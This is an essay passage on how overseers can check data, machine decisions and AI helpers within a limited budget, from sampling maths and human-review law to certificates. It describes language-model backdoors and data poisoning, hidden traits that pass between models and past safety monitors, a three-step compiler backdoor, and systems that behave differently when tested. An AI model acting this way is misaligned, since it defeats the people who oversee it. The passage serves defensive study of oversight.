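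A larger dataset therefore means more work for the inspector but not for the attacker. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If the clean documents were about as long, an inspector would have to read roughly 86,000 randomly chosen documents from the smallest model's training text for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. For the largest model, she would have to read about 1.9 million.

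Making a model write gibberish is a fairly harmless attack, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. But Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, to make models comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

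A computer can also find gibberish easily, so an inspector who suspected this attack could search for it instead of reading documents at random. She would have to read at random if she had no idea what the attacker had planted.

### Contradictions between files

A sample is much less useful if the 1,000 bad files are bad only in pairs. Suppose they come from 500 pairs of parents who each claim the same child. To see a contradiction, the director must have both files of a pair in her sample. If she samples n of the N files, each file has a chance of n/N of being included, so both files of a given pair have a chance of about (n/N)². She can therefore expect 500 × (n/N)² complete pairs. As with single files, a 95% chance of finding at least one requires an expected number of about three:

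500 × (n/N)² ≈ 3, so n ≈ N × √(3/500) ≈ 775,000

Reading 775,000 files would take 65 working years. The files form about 300 billion pairs (775,000² divided by two), and comparing the two files in each pair, at one second per pair, would take nearly 42,000 more working years.

By contrast, a sample of 30,000 would probably contain about three of the parents' files, but the chance that any two belonged together would be less than half a percent. The director would have read files that were part of a contradiction but had no reason to stop at them.

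Drawing random pairs instead of random files would not reduce the number of comparisons she needs. Only 500 of the 50 trillion pairs are contradictory, so the rule of three still gives 300 billion comparisons. Contradictions that span larger groups of files require larger samples. For M groups of k files, the required sample is about N × (3/M)^(1/k). If the bad files came in 333 groups of three siblings, whose claims conflicted only when someone read all three, she would need about 2.1 million files.

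These numbers are so large because the contradictions are rare and involve more than one file. Sampling works well for common relationships. If one household in 20 had files that disagreed about the rent, a few hundred randomly chosen households would be enough to show it.

The director could also draw files at random and search the whole archive for the child named in each one. She would then need to draw only one of the two parents' files, which reduces the sample from 775,000 files back to 30,000. But if a search found no second file, she would have to trust that result.

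Combinations of training examples can also matter. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke et al., 2026) showed that poisoned examples with little or no effect on their own can create a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind.

### Files that look normal

The sample sizes so far are large enough only if the director recognises every bad file or pair she sees. If she recognises a bad file only with probability d, the sample she needs grows from 3/p to 3/(pd). At the 30% miss rate from Wolfe's experiments, she would need about 43,000 files instead of 30,000. If she could never recognise one, d would be zero, and she would find nothing wrong even if she read all 10 million files.

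Whether an inspector can detect a property depends on the tools they use. A forged payslip might fool every caseworker who reads it and still be exposed by a phone call to the employer. AI researchers have found a harder case, in which they know exactly which data are affected but cannot distinguish them from unaffected data by reading them.

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the preference, they fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) that students chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Students also picked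 up misbehaviour from numbers written by badly behaved teachers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect seems to depend on the two models being closely related. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theorem from the original work, which states that if a student starts with the same parameters as the teacher's base model, one small enough training step on anything the teacher generates moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The subject of the text makes no difference, which would explain why filtering out references to owls doesn't help.

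van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment with models that anyone can download. They gave each student 10,000 examples and trained control students on numbers from a model with no added preference. The effect was sometimes enormous. With Qwen, a Chinese model, control students named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of their answers about politicians, while students of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%.

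The researchers also trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher with a preference from the control numbers. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A better classifier might do better, since the student learns the preference from the numbers and they must therefore contain some trace of it. A person reading a few hundred lists of numbers would be very unlikely to find that trace.

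Ordinary sentences can also carry a preference. Gisler and colleagues had teacher models reword sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and used another model to discard any version that changed the meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral one. The gap was still 18 points when every sentence the teacher reworded insulted dolphins. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and it was not significant for owls.

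Later work has found the effect inconsistent. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments, a model called Ministral showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favorite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect to LoRA, a popular, low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. It also usually weakened when the model's standing instructions in the test differed from those in training.

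This is good evidence that the effect is fragile in the downloadable models that Nief and colleagues studied. They could not check whether it also explains the results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, but *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports similar patterns of transfer in Qwen, Mistral and a version of Llama 3.1. Nobody can yet predict which models and training methods are safe.

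Harmless-looking data can be a problem even when it does not pass between related models. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety monitor and still make a small model misbehave.

Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping track of which model produced the data and testing that model for unwanted traits, which may work better than inspecting the data itself. This works only if the inspector knows what to test for. Egan and colleagues developed a method for finding traits that nobody has thought to test for. They take several different datasets from one teacher model, fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on each, and record how its parameters change. Skills such as coding should change the parameters by different amounts from one dataset to the next, while a hidden trait should change them in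 nearly the same way every time. The method picks out the most consistent change, which researchers can then exaggerate to see how the model behaves.

In their tests, this revealed the teachers' favourite animals without any hint of what to look for, and removing the change suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. But the method always picks out some change, even if there is no hidden trait, so a person still has to judge what the exaggerated model is doing. It also requires several varied datasets from the same teacher and a copy of the base model. An inspector who had only one batch of data and didn't know which model wrote it could not use the method.

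## What happens when people must approve machine decisions at scale

A random sample can show the director roughly how often the system errs, but it doesn't protect an applicant whose file she didn't draw. Organisations often try to protect everyone by having a person approve each decision before it takes effect. Suppose the agency hires 20 reviewers to do this. The protection they offer depends on what they would do with a wrong decision.

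### Effective and nominal oversight

Oversight is effective if the review would probably change the outcome when the decision is wrong, and nominal if the review takes place but would rarely do so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines effective overseers as those who can detect faulty outputs and step in to prevent harm.

Suppose two reviewers each approve the same 100 correct denials, one after reading every file and the other without opening any. Their records are identical, and neither has harmed anyone. If the system then misreads a payslip and wrongly issues a denial, the first reviewer would probably reverse it, while the second would approve it.

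Faas and colleagues list four conditions, taken from earlier research, that an overseer must meet. She needs the power to change the decision, enough knowledge to recognise a mistake, control over her own conduct (she isn't exhausted or drunk, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. If one is missing, the other three may not help. For example, a reviewer who spots a misread payslip but has no authority to reopen the file can't protect the applicant.

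### When decisions outrun reviewers

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that a large enough volume of decisions makes review nominal even if every reviewer follows the rules. They write about software companies where AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own, produce code and a person approves each change. If decisions need approval no faster than a person can meaningfully verify them, reviewers can understand what they approve. If decisions come much faster than that, reviewers still have the authority to approve them but no longer have time to understand them. They use the term "responsibility vacuum" for this situation, in which nobody has both the authority to approve a decision and an understanding of it.

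The agency's 20 reviewers work a total of 40,000 hours a year. At ten minutes a file, they can properly check 240,000 files a year (H). The agency has 10 million files a year (G), about 42 times as many. If the reviewers must approve every file, they have 14.4 seconds for each, enough to read about 57 words. Reviewing only the million denials would give them 2.4 minutes for each.

Faas and colleagues gave 12 experts in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or 14.6 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI tended to go wrong, or to concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops were meant to inform the design of better software and did not measure how many errors the experts caught.

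Romanchuk and Bondar's argument depends on speed, but it also assumes that each decision needs its own sign-off, that the organisation values throughput over careful checking, and that nobody is responsible for the batch as a whole. They propose making someone responsible for a batch or for the system. The agency's director already has this responsibility, because the director signs for the whole year's results, but the signature does not show whether those results are right.

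The least convincing step in Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is the claim that verification collapses at some threshold instead of getting gradually worse. They offer no measurements, and say their argument requires only that a threshold exists, whatever its value. But some errors take much less time to find than others. In 14 seconds, a reviewer might well notice a payslip in somebody else's name, but would have no chance of finding an error that depends on three documents.

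Reviewing every denial quickly could even correct more mistakes than reviewing a sample carefully. Suppose 2% of the million denials, or 20,000, are wrong. If the reviewers carefully read 240,000 randomly chosen denials, they will see about 4,800 of the wrong ones, and if they miss 30% of those, they will correct about 3,360. If they instead spend 2.4 minutes on every denial, they will correct more than that as long as they catch at least 17% of the errors. The agency would have to measure the reviewers' performance at both speeds to know which was better.

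Organisations often respond to failures by adding automated checks. Software companies run tests on each change and show the reviewer a green mark if it passes. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that such tests catch errors, but argue that they also draw attention away from the code, because a green mark takes far less time to read. At the agency, a file might arrive with marks for "identity confirmed" and "income verified", and a hurried reviewer might approve it based on those marks alone. The checks could make the agency's decisions more accurate while making her approval weaker evidence that she had read the file, because the log would show the same approval either way.

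*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that faster production need not lead to more failures. However, a company reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best fix, so the figure would not include undetected faults.

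### Denials at Cigna and profiles in Poland

The American health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to check the diagnosis on a claim against a list of diagnoses Cigna accepted for that test or procedure. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total.

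Cigna replied that the program speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. This is a reasonable defence of automating the simplest claims. If a policy excludes a test for a particular diagnosis, a doctor who reads the patient's records may have nothing to add. But a mismatch could also come from a mistyped code or an unusual medical need, and nobody could discover that in 1.2 seconds. Patients sued in California in 2023, alleging that Cigna had not given their claims the individual review they were due. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case and let others proceed.

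From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Staff could change a profile they disagreed with, but Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015), in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, reported that they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. The reported reasons included lack of time and worry about supervisors' reactions. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its constitutional court objected to the legal basis for collecting the data.

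A low override rate looks like proof that staff were rubber-stamping, but the same rate could come from careful staff overseeing an accurate system. Suppose the system is wrong in a share e of cases. Reviewers change a share c of the wrong decisions and, by mistake, a share f of the right ones. The share they change altogether is

ec + (1 − e)f

Suppose for simplicity that f is zero. Reviewers will override 0.5% of the system's decisions if it is wrong in 0.5% of cases and they catch every error, or if it is wrong in 10% of cases and they catch only one error in 20. Oversight is effective in the first case but nominal in the second. The Polish figure is not enough to tell these cases apart without an independent estimate of how many profiles were wrong. Staff who disagreed with a profile might also have changed an answer in the questionnaire, which would not count as an override.

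The Cigna figure is more informative because it measures how long the doctors spent reviewing claims. A doctor who spent about a second on a claim could not have found an error that was visible only in the patient's records, however accurate PxDx was.

The agency could estimate c directly by mixing 200 denials known to be wrong into the reviewers' ordinary work. If the reviewers reversed 140, their catch rate would be about 70%, with a standard error of about three percentage points. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones, and the agency would have to intercept the files before any applicant received a wrong decision.

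### Experiments with human overseers

Experiments can measure whether people change wrong decisions, because the researchers know which ones are wrong. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany as they made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some worked with an ordinary system that discriminated, and others with one programmed to be fair.

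The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. They made less gender-biased choices with the fair system, though their own prejudices still influenced their decisions. In interviews, participants put their companies' interests ahead of fairness, and their answers suggested a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation. Outside the laboratory, reviewers may also have little chance of noticing discrimination, because it often shows up only as a pattern across many decisions and they see one plausible rejection at a time.

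*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate than the people, and better than the people alone when the people were more accurate. The AI systems in these experiments are now several generations old, so the size of the average loss is weak evidence about current systems.

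Reviewers can correct most of a system's errors and still make the overall results worse. This follows from the arithmetic of overrides and doesn't depend on any particular model. Suppose an agency's system is wrong 2% of the time, and reviewers correct 70% of its errors but also wrongly change 2% of its right decisions. They fix 1.4% of all decisions and spoil 1.96%, which leaves the agency with more errors than before. If the system were wrong 10% of the time, the same reviewers would clearly reduce errors. Even when review adds errors, the agency might still want it if the errors reviewers caught did much more harm than the ones they introduced.

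In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers do better when the system shows its work. They ran three studies at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, each with 12 people. Their AI agent browsed the web and displayed a trace, which is a record of its plan, actions and reasons for them.

In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year would save with annual passes. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, participant and agent together got this task wrong in 10 of 12 attempts, a recipe-collecting task wrong in 5 of 10, and a pizza order wrong in 1 of 9. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log that listed three items in the basket when there were two.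 Participants also complained that the traces were long and repetitive.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a trace. People found errors least often with a flowchart of the agent's process and most often with a display organised around the requirements of the task. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. But participants felt lost when a display showed too little of the process.

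For the third study, the researchers used these findings to build a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster than with the old display, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. The study had only 12 participants, so these estimates are rough, and a larger study might find a real gain in accuracy. But an agency that judged a new display by its reviewers' speed and confidence could easily conclude that oversight had improved when it hadn't.

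### Automation bias, fatigue and loss of skill

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that prolonged use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They bring together several effects that psychologists have studied in other kinds of automation.

People agree with an AI more often if they see its answer before forming their own. This anchoring adds to automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's recommendation. The agency could hide the system's verdict until the reviewer has recorded hers. That should make her judgment more independent, but each file would then take the full ten minutes, and the 20 reviewers have time to do this for only one file in 42.

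AI agents often ask permission before they continue, and users who have approved one harmless request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. An accurate system makes this approval fatigue worse, because almost every request is harmless and people are already more likely to miss errors when errors are rare.

Reviewers also lose skill, though this takes longer. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: as a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are less prepared to step in when it fails. A caseworker who has spent five years approving the system's decisions may have forgotten how to assess a difficult disability claim, and a new recruit may never have learned. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers take shortcuts with AI agents, such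 as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue, and keeping up their skills in the work itself. They also want software to slow users down at important moments. Lost attention and lost skill need different remedies because a reviewer may recover her attention after a night's rest, but regaining skill takes practice on real cases. All of these measures use working time, so reviewers would approve fewer files.

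The evidence that AI agents in particular cause lasting harm to people's skills is still thin. Some of it comes from users' own accounts, and Mitchell and colleagues describe much of the rest as early or emerging. They also warn that careless approvals could reinforce mistakes in future systems, because developers train many models on people's reactions to model outputs.

### Legal duties of human review

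The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who may receive benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. Under a separate article, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

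The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2026 but postponed them. According to *AI’s human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026), most global companies must comply by December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices is August 2028. McClune complains that nobody says exactly how to comply. Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision or minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

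According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California rules that start on 1 January 2027 apply only when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business can therefore avoid the rules by adding a reviewer, so regulators need to be able to tell a real review from a nominal one.

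Colorado's law, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers public benefits as well as areas such as jobs, housing and loans. The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules for it on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains them for recruiters. If a system scores, ranks or recommends a candidate and the employer sees the result before deciding, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided:

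- independently reviewed substantial information other than the system's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and the expertise to conduct that review

Evidence that the employer has sometimes decided against the system's output also counts. This is sensible as one item among several but, as with any override rate, a manager who reversed a few recommendations at random could produce the same record as one who had found real mistakes.

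If an employer fails to rebut the presumption, its system falls under the law and further duties follow, but the failure is not itself a violation. Staney reports that a rejected candidate must receive an explanation of the system's role within 30 days. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer has 45 days to complete it, and AI "may not assist" the reviewer. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) notes that the rules also specify when a company may decline such a request.

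Earlier drafts suggest what the state wanted. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes a draft that would have required the reviewer to be independent, trained on the system and able to override the decision. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an organisation would also fail to comply if it could not explain how the system influenced a decision. That would be a serious obstacle for a system whose reasons nobody could explain.

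It is unclear when anyone will enforce the rules. In April 2026, a federal court suspended enforcement of Colorado's earlier AI law in a case brought by Elon Musk's xAI. Staney reports that the suspension will last until two weeks after the judge rules. The attorney general's office had said that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement is not binding. He asked for at least 12 months to comply and an estimate of what the rules would cost.

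### Whether a duty can make review effective

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He objected that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look safe. A government can then adopt a system it should have rejected, point to the official who checks the system's decisions, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

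Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm for the decision is appropriate, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead. Before its system denied any claims, the benefits agency might have to publish the share of planted errors its reviewers caught.

Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that American courts could not follow agencies' technical reasoning, and so came to rely increasingly on whether agencies had followed the right procedures. Agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their latest inventory, and Caputo proposes that courts should instead give weight to audits of an agency's AI systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit can cover many decisions, so the work of oversight need not grow as fast as the number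 of decisions. But an audit that correctly measured a 1% error rate would not identify which applicants had received the wrong decisions.

The best reply to Green's first objection is that many duties fail because they require only that a person be present. A law can also require that the reviewer has enough time, sees the original evidence and can overturn the decision without being punished for it, and it can make the organisation prove all this. Cigna's doctors would have struggled to show that 1.2 seconds was the time reasonably necessary. Colorado's rules move in this direction, but they require evidence about how the review took place, and a reviewer with plenty of time and authority may still defer to the machine, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often did. A test with planted errors would come closer to measuring whether reviewers catch the machine's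 mistakes.

Colorado's right to request a review also eases the throughput problem, because reviewers examine only contested decisions. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal when it considered adding one test to its program. If 5% of the agency's million rejected applicants asked for a review, the agency would have 50,000 files to read, well below the 240,000 that 20 reviewers can handle in a year. If all the requests arrived together, it would need about 33 reviewers to finish within 45 days.

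The other 950,000 applicants would get no review. The ban on AI assistance stops a reviewer from deferring to a second machine, but without AI to search the archive, she might never find a file that contradicts the one she is reading.

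## What makes trust in a machine helper checkable

Suppose the agency gives its reviewers an AI that can search the archive. A reviewer asks whether any file contradicts the one she is reading, and the AI reports that none does. She would see the same reply whether the AI had searched all 10 million files perfectly or a fault had made it skip half of them. This is unverifiable trust, in which she relies on a helper whose failure she could not detect within her inspection budget.

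Trust in a particular answer is checkable if the overseer could do something within her budget that would probably expose the answer if it were false, whether through error or deceit. This depends on the answer, the budget and the records she can reach, so whether trust in the same helper is checkable can change from day to day.

Trust in someone's word can still be checkable. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a person can reasonably believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think an expert has it. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, recounts that Hardwig said he believed many things for which he had no evidence, because the world is too big and one person's time and intellect are too limited to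 gather it all. But people also rely on testimony they could check. If a colleague tells the director that two files contradict each other, she might take his word, but she could easily read both, and he knows she could.

Trust can also be checkable when nobody understands how the helper works. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to a person if her nature prevents her from knowing everything about the process that bears on whether its result is justified. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from people's limitations. But an opaque helper's answer can still be easy to check. If an AI splits a 200-digit number into two factors, anyone with a computer can multiply them to check the answer, without knowing how the AI found them.

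Unreliability is also different, because it concerns how often a helper fails, not whether anyone would find out. If a helper reports 50 contradictions and 45 are imaginary, it is unreliable, but the director could discover this in under 17 hours by reading the files. A helper that is right in 999 of 1,000 searches may be far more useful, but she might never learn which search it got wrong.

### Who checks the checker

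Having a second helper check the first one's work doesn't solve the agency's problem, because the director can't check the second helper's work either, and the same would be true of a third. The chain of checks has to end with something she can check herself or something she trusts without checking.

She might hope to end it by asking a programmer to read the helper's code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) why this may not be enough. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers usually build each new version with an older one. Thompson described an attack that takes advantage of this:

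1. Change the compiler so that when it translates the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Change it again so that when it translates a compiler, it adds both changes to the result.
3. Build and install this compiler, then delete the changes from its source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the secret password still works. A suspicious programmer who rebuilds the compiler from the clean source has to use the installed compiler, which puts both changes back. At the agency, a search program could likewise skip certain files even if someone had read every line of its source code and found no instruction to skip them.

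The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a partial defence called diverse double-compiling. If the agency suspects compiler A and has its source code, it can translate that code with an unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave as A's source code specifies, although its machine code will differ from A's. The agency then uses the new compiler to translate A's source code again. This second output should match A bit for bit if A came from that source code, and should differ if someone has hidden a backdoor in A.

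Wheeler's method assumes that the second compiler, T, doesn't contain the same trap as the compiler being tested, A. T can be slow or badly written, and can even have its own backdoors if they don't affect this translation. The translation must also give identical output every time. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, which somebody still has to read. But to defeat the check, an attacker must corrupt two unrelated compilers in compatible ways. The method has no obvious equivalent for an AI helper, because the helper's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers and there is no readable source code to compare them with.

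### Track records and second opinions

Perhaps the director doesn't need to check the helper's work if the helper has a good enough record. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, points out that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which calculate with random numbers, even though they were impossible to understand in practice.

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends this kind of trust under the name computational reliabilism. On this account, people can be justified in believing a simulation's result if the process that produced it usually gives right results, even if nobody can follow all its steps. Besides looking at the program's history of successes and failures, people can test it against known answers, see whether small changes to its assumptions alter the result, and draw on experts' knowledge of the subject.

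This is a good reply for much of the agency's routine work. Suppose the director's staff compare 3,000 randomly chosen payslips with the incomes that the helper read from them. At one minute each, this takes 50 hours. If they find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the helper's error rate is below one in 1,000, and nobody needs to know how it reads payslips. But the result applies only to payslips like the ones they checked. If employers adopt a new format in January, or a new law changes what counts as income, the helper will be doing a different job from the one the staff tested.

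A track record also provides little evidence about failures that are rare or hard to see. If a helper reports once a year that no two files contradict each other, and ten years pass without a known mistake, the director can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a mistake in any one year is below about 26%, and even this assumes that someone would have noticed a mistake. If the contradictions stay hidden, a helper that misses them every year will have the same perfect record as one that is always right.

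Tests can mislead too if the helper behaves differently during them. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. The backdoored models trained by Souly and colleagues wrote normally unless their input contained the trigger phrase, so a test without that phrase would not have exposed them. The agency could make its tests look like ordinary work, as with the errors planted for human reviewers, but a helper that reads more carefully than the people who wrote the tests may still recognise them.

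A second opinion raises similar problems. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. She can listen to their arguments and see how well each answers the other. She can also check each expert's credentials, track record and possible gain from the advice, and find out how many other experts agree with each. The director could do much of this if helpers from two companies gave opposite answers.

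Goldman warned against simply counting how many experts agree. If a guru's follower would repeat whatever the guru said, the follower's agreement is worth nothing. In general, the strength of a second helper's agreement depends on the ratio

P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong)

A blind follower agrees whether the first helper is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the director learns nothing from its agreement. If the second helper agrees 95% of the time when the first is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong, the ratio is 19, so its agreement makes the odds that the first is right 19 times higher. Two helpers built on the same AI model may be much closer to the guru and the follower than their different names suggest.

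Goldman thought that experts' past records might be a novice's best evidence, though the novice seems to need expertise to judge them. He answered this problem with the example of an eclipse. Few people can calculate when the next one will happen, but once an astronomer has predicted the date, anyone can go outside and look.

### Certificates

A certificate is a short piece of evidence that lets someone check a claim without redoing the work behind it. Two factors of a 200-digit number, each greater than 1, are a certificate that it isn't prime. Two contradictory files are a certificate that an archive contains a contradiction, however many comparisons it took to find them.

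The certificate for "this file was altered" would be the file and an original to compare it with, such as the employer's copy of the payslip. With the file alone, a reviewer could detect only a clumsy forgery.

The claim "no file was altered" has no equally short certificate in general. A check that skips one file gives the same result whether or not that file was altered, so any check that guarantees the claim must depend on every file. The same reasoning applies to "no two files contradict each other". Some protocols let an overseer certify claims of absence by questioning a powerful helper at length, which takes more than producing a file.

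Some ways of storing data make it easier to show that a record isn't there. If an index lists every child in order of identity number, a helper can show that child 4417 isn't in it by pointing out that 4416 and 4418 are next to each other. The director must then trust that the index is complete and in order.

Preparation can also help detect alterations. On the day applications close, the agency could calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole archive, a string of perhaps 64 characters that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single letter. If the director keeps a copy, an independent computer can recalculate the fingerprint a year later and she can compare the two strings in a minute. A match would be strong evidence that nobody had changed the archive since applications closed, but it would not show whether an applicant had forged a payslip before submitting it.

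The claim that fewer than 2% of denials are wrong depends on many files. If a helper estimates a higher rate, it can list 30,000 denials that it classifies as wrong. The director can pick 100 of these at random and read them in under 17 hours. If 90 are wrong, the list almost certainly contains more than the 20,000 wrong denials needed to make the claim false. A helper that estimates a rate below 2% can't support its estimate with a similar list. But if the files are genuine, the director can estimate the rate herself from a random sample of all the denials, without relying on the helper.

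### A proof too long to read

Mathematicians have faced the same problem with proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions share one. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases, far more than anyone could verify by hand. Three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether this was a proof in the traditional sense, since no mathematician had surveyed all of it. He compared relying on the computer to accepting a theorem on the word of a revered genius.

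In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The four-colour theorem now has a formal proof. AI can now write formal proofs in days, but mathematicians once had to write them by hand. Hales reports that the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 working years.

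Lean, the most popular language for formal proofs among mathematicians, has a small program called a kernel that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules. The kernel should reject an invalid step even if the person or AI that wrote the proof was careless or dishonest. The director would therefore have to trust only the checking, not the helper that found the proof.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's AI, Claude, and published the proof on 20 November 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 about the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that every zero of the function, apart from those at the negative even numbers, has a real part of ½. This rules out zeros at infinitely many other points. A finite proof is possible because all the zeros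 follow from one definition, whereas the agency's files record separate facts about separate people.

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. At five seconds a line, one person would need nearly 12 working years just to look at it. The community did not try to read it before accepting it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the files by the next day. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and several checkers had accepted the proof.

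The checks were quick compared with reading the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker, con-leche, took three minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and an independent checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80. Sutherland also published the exported proof with its fingerprint, so that anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can check the same file.

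### Two bugs and a false proof

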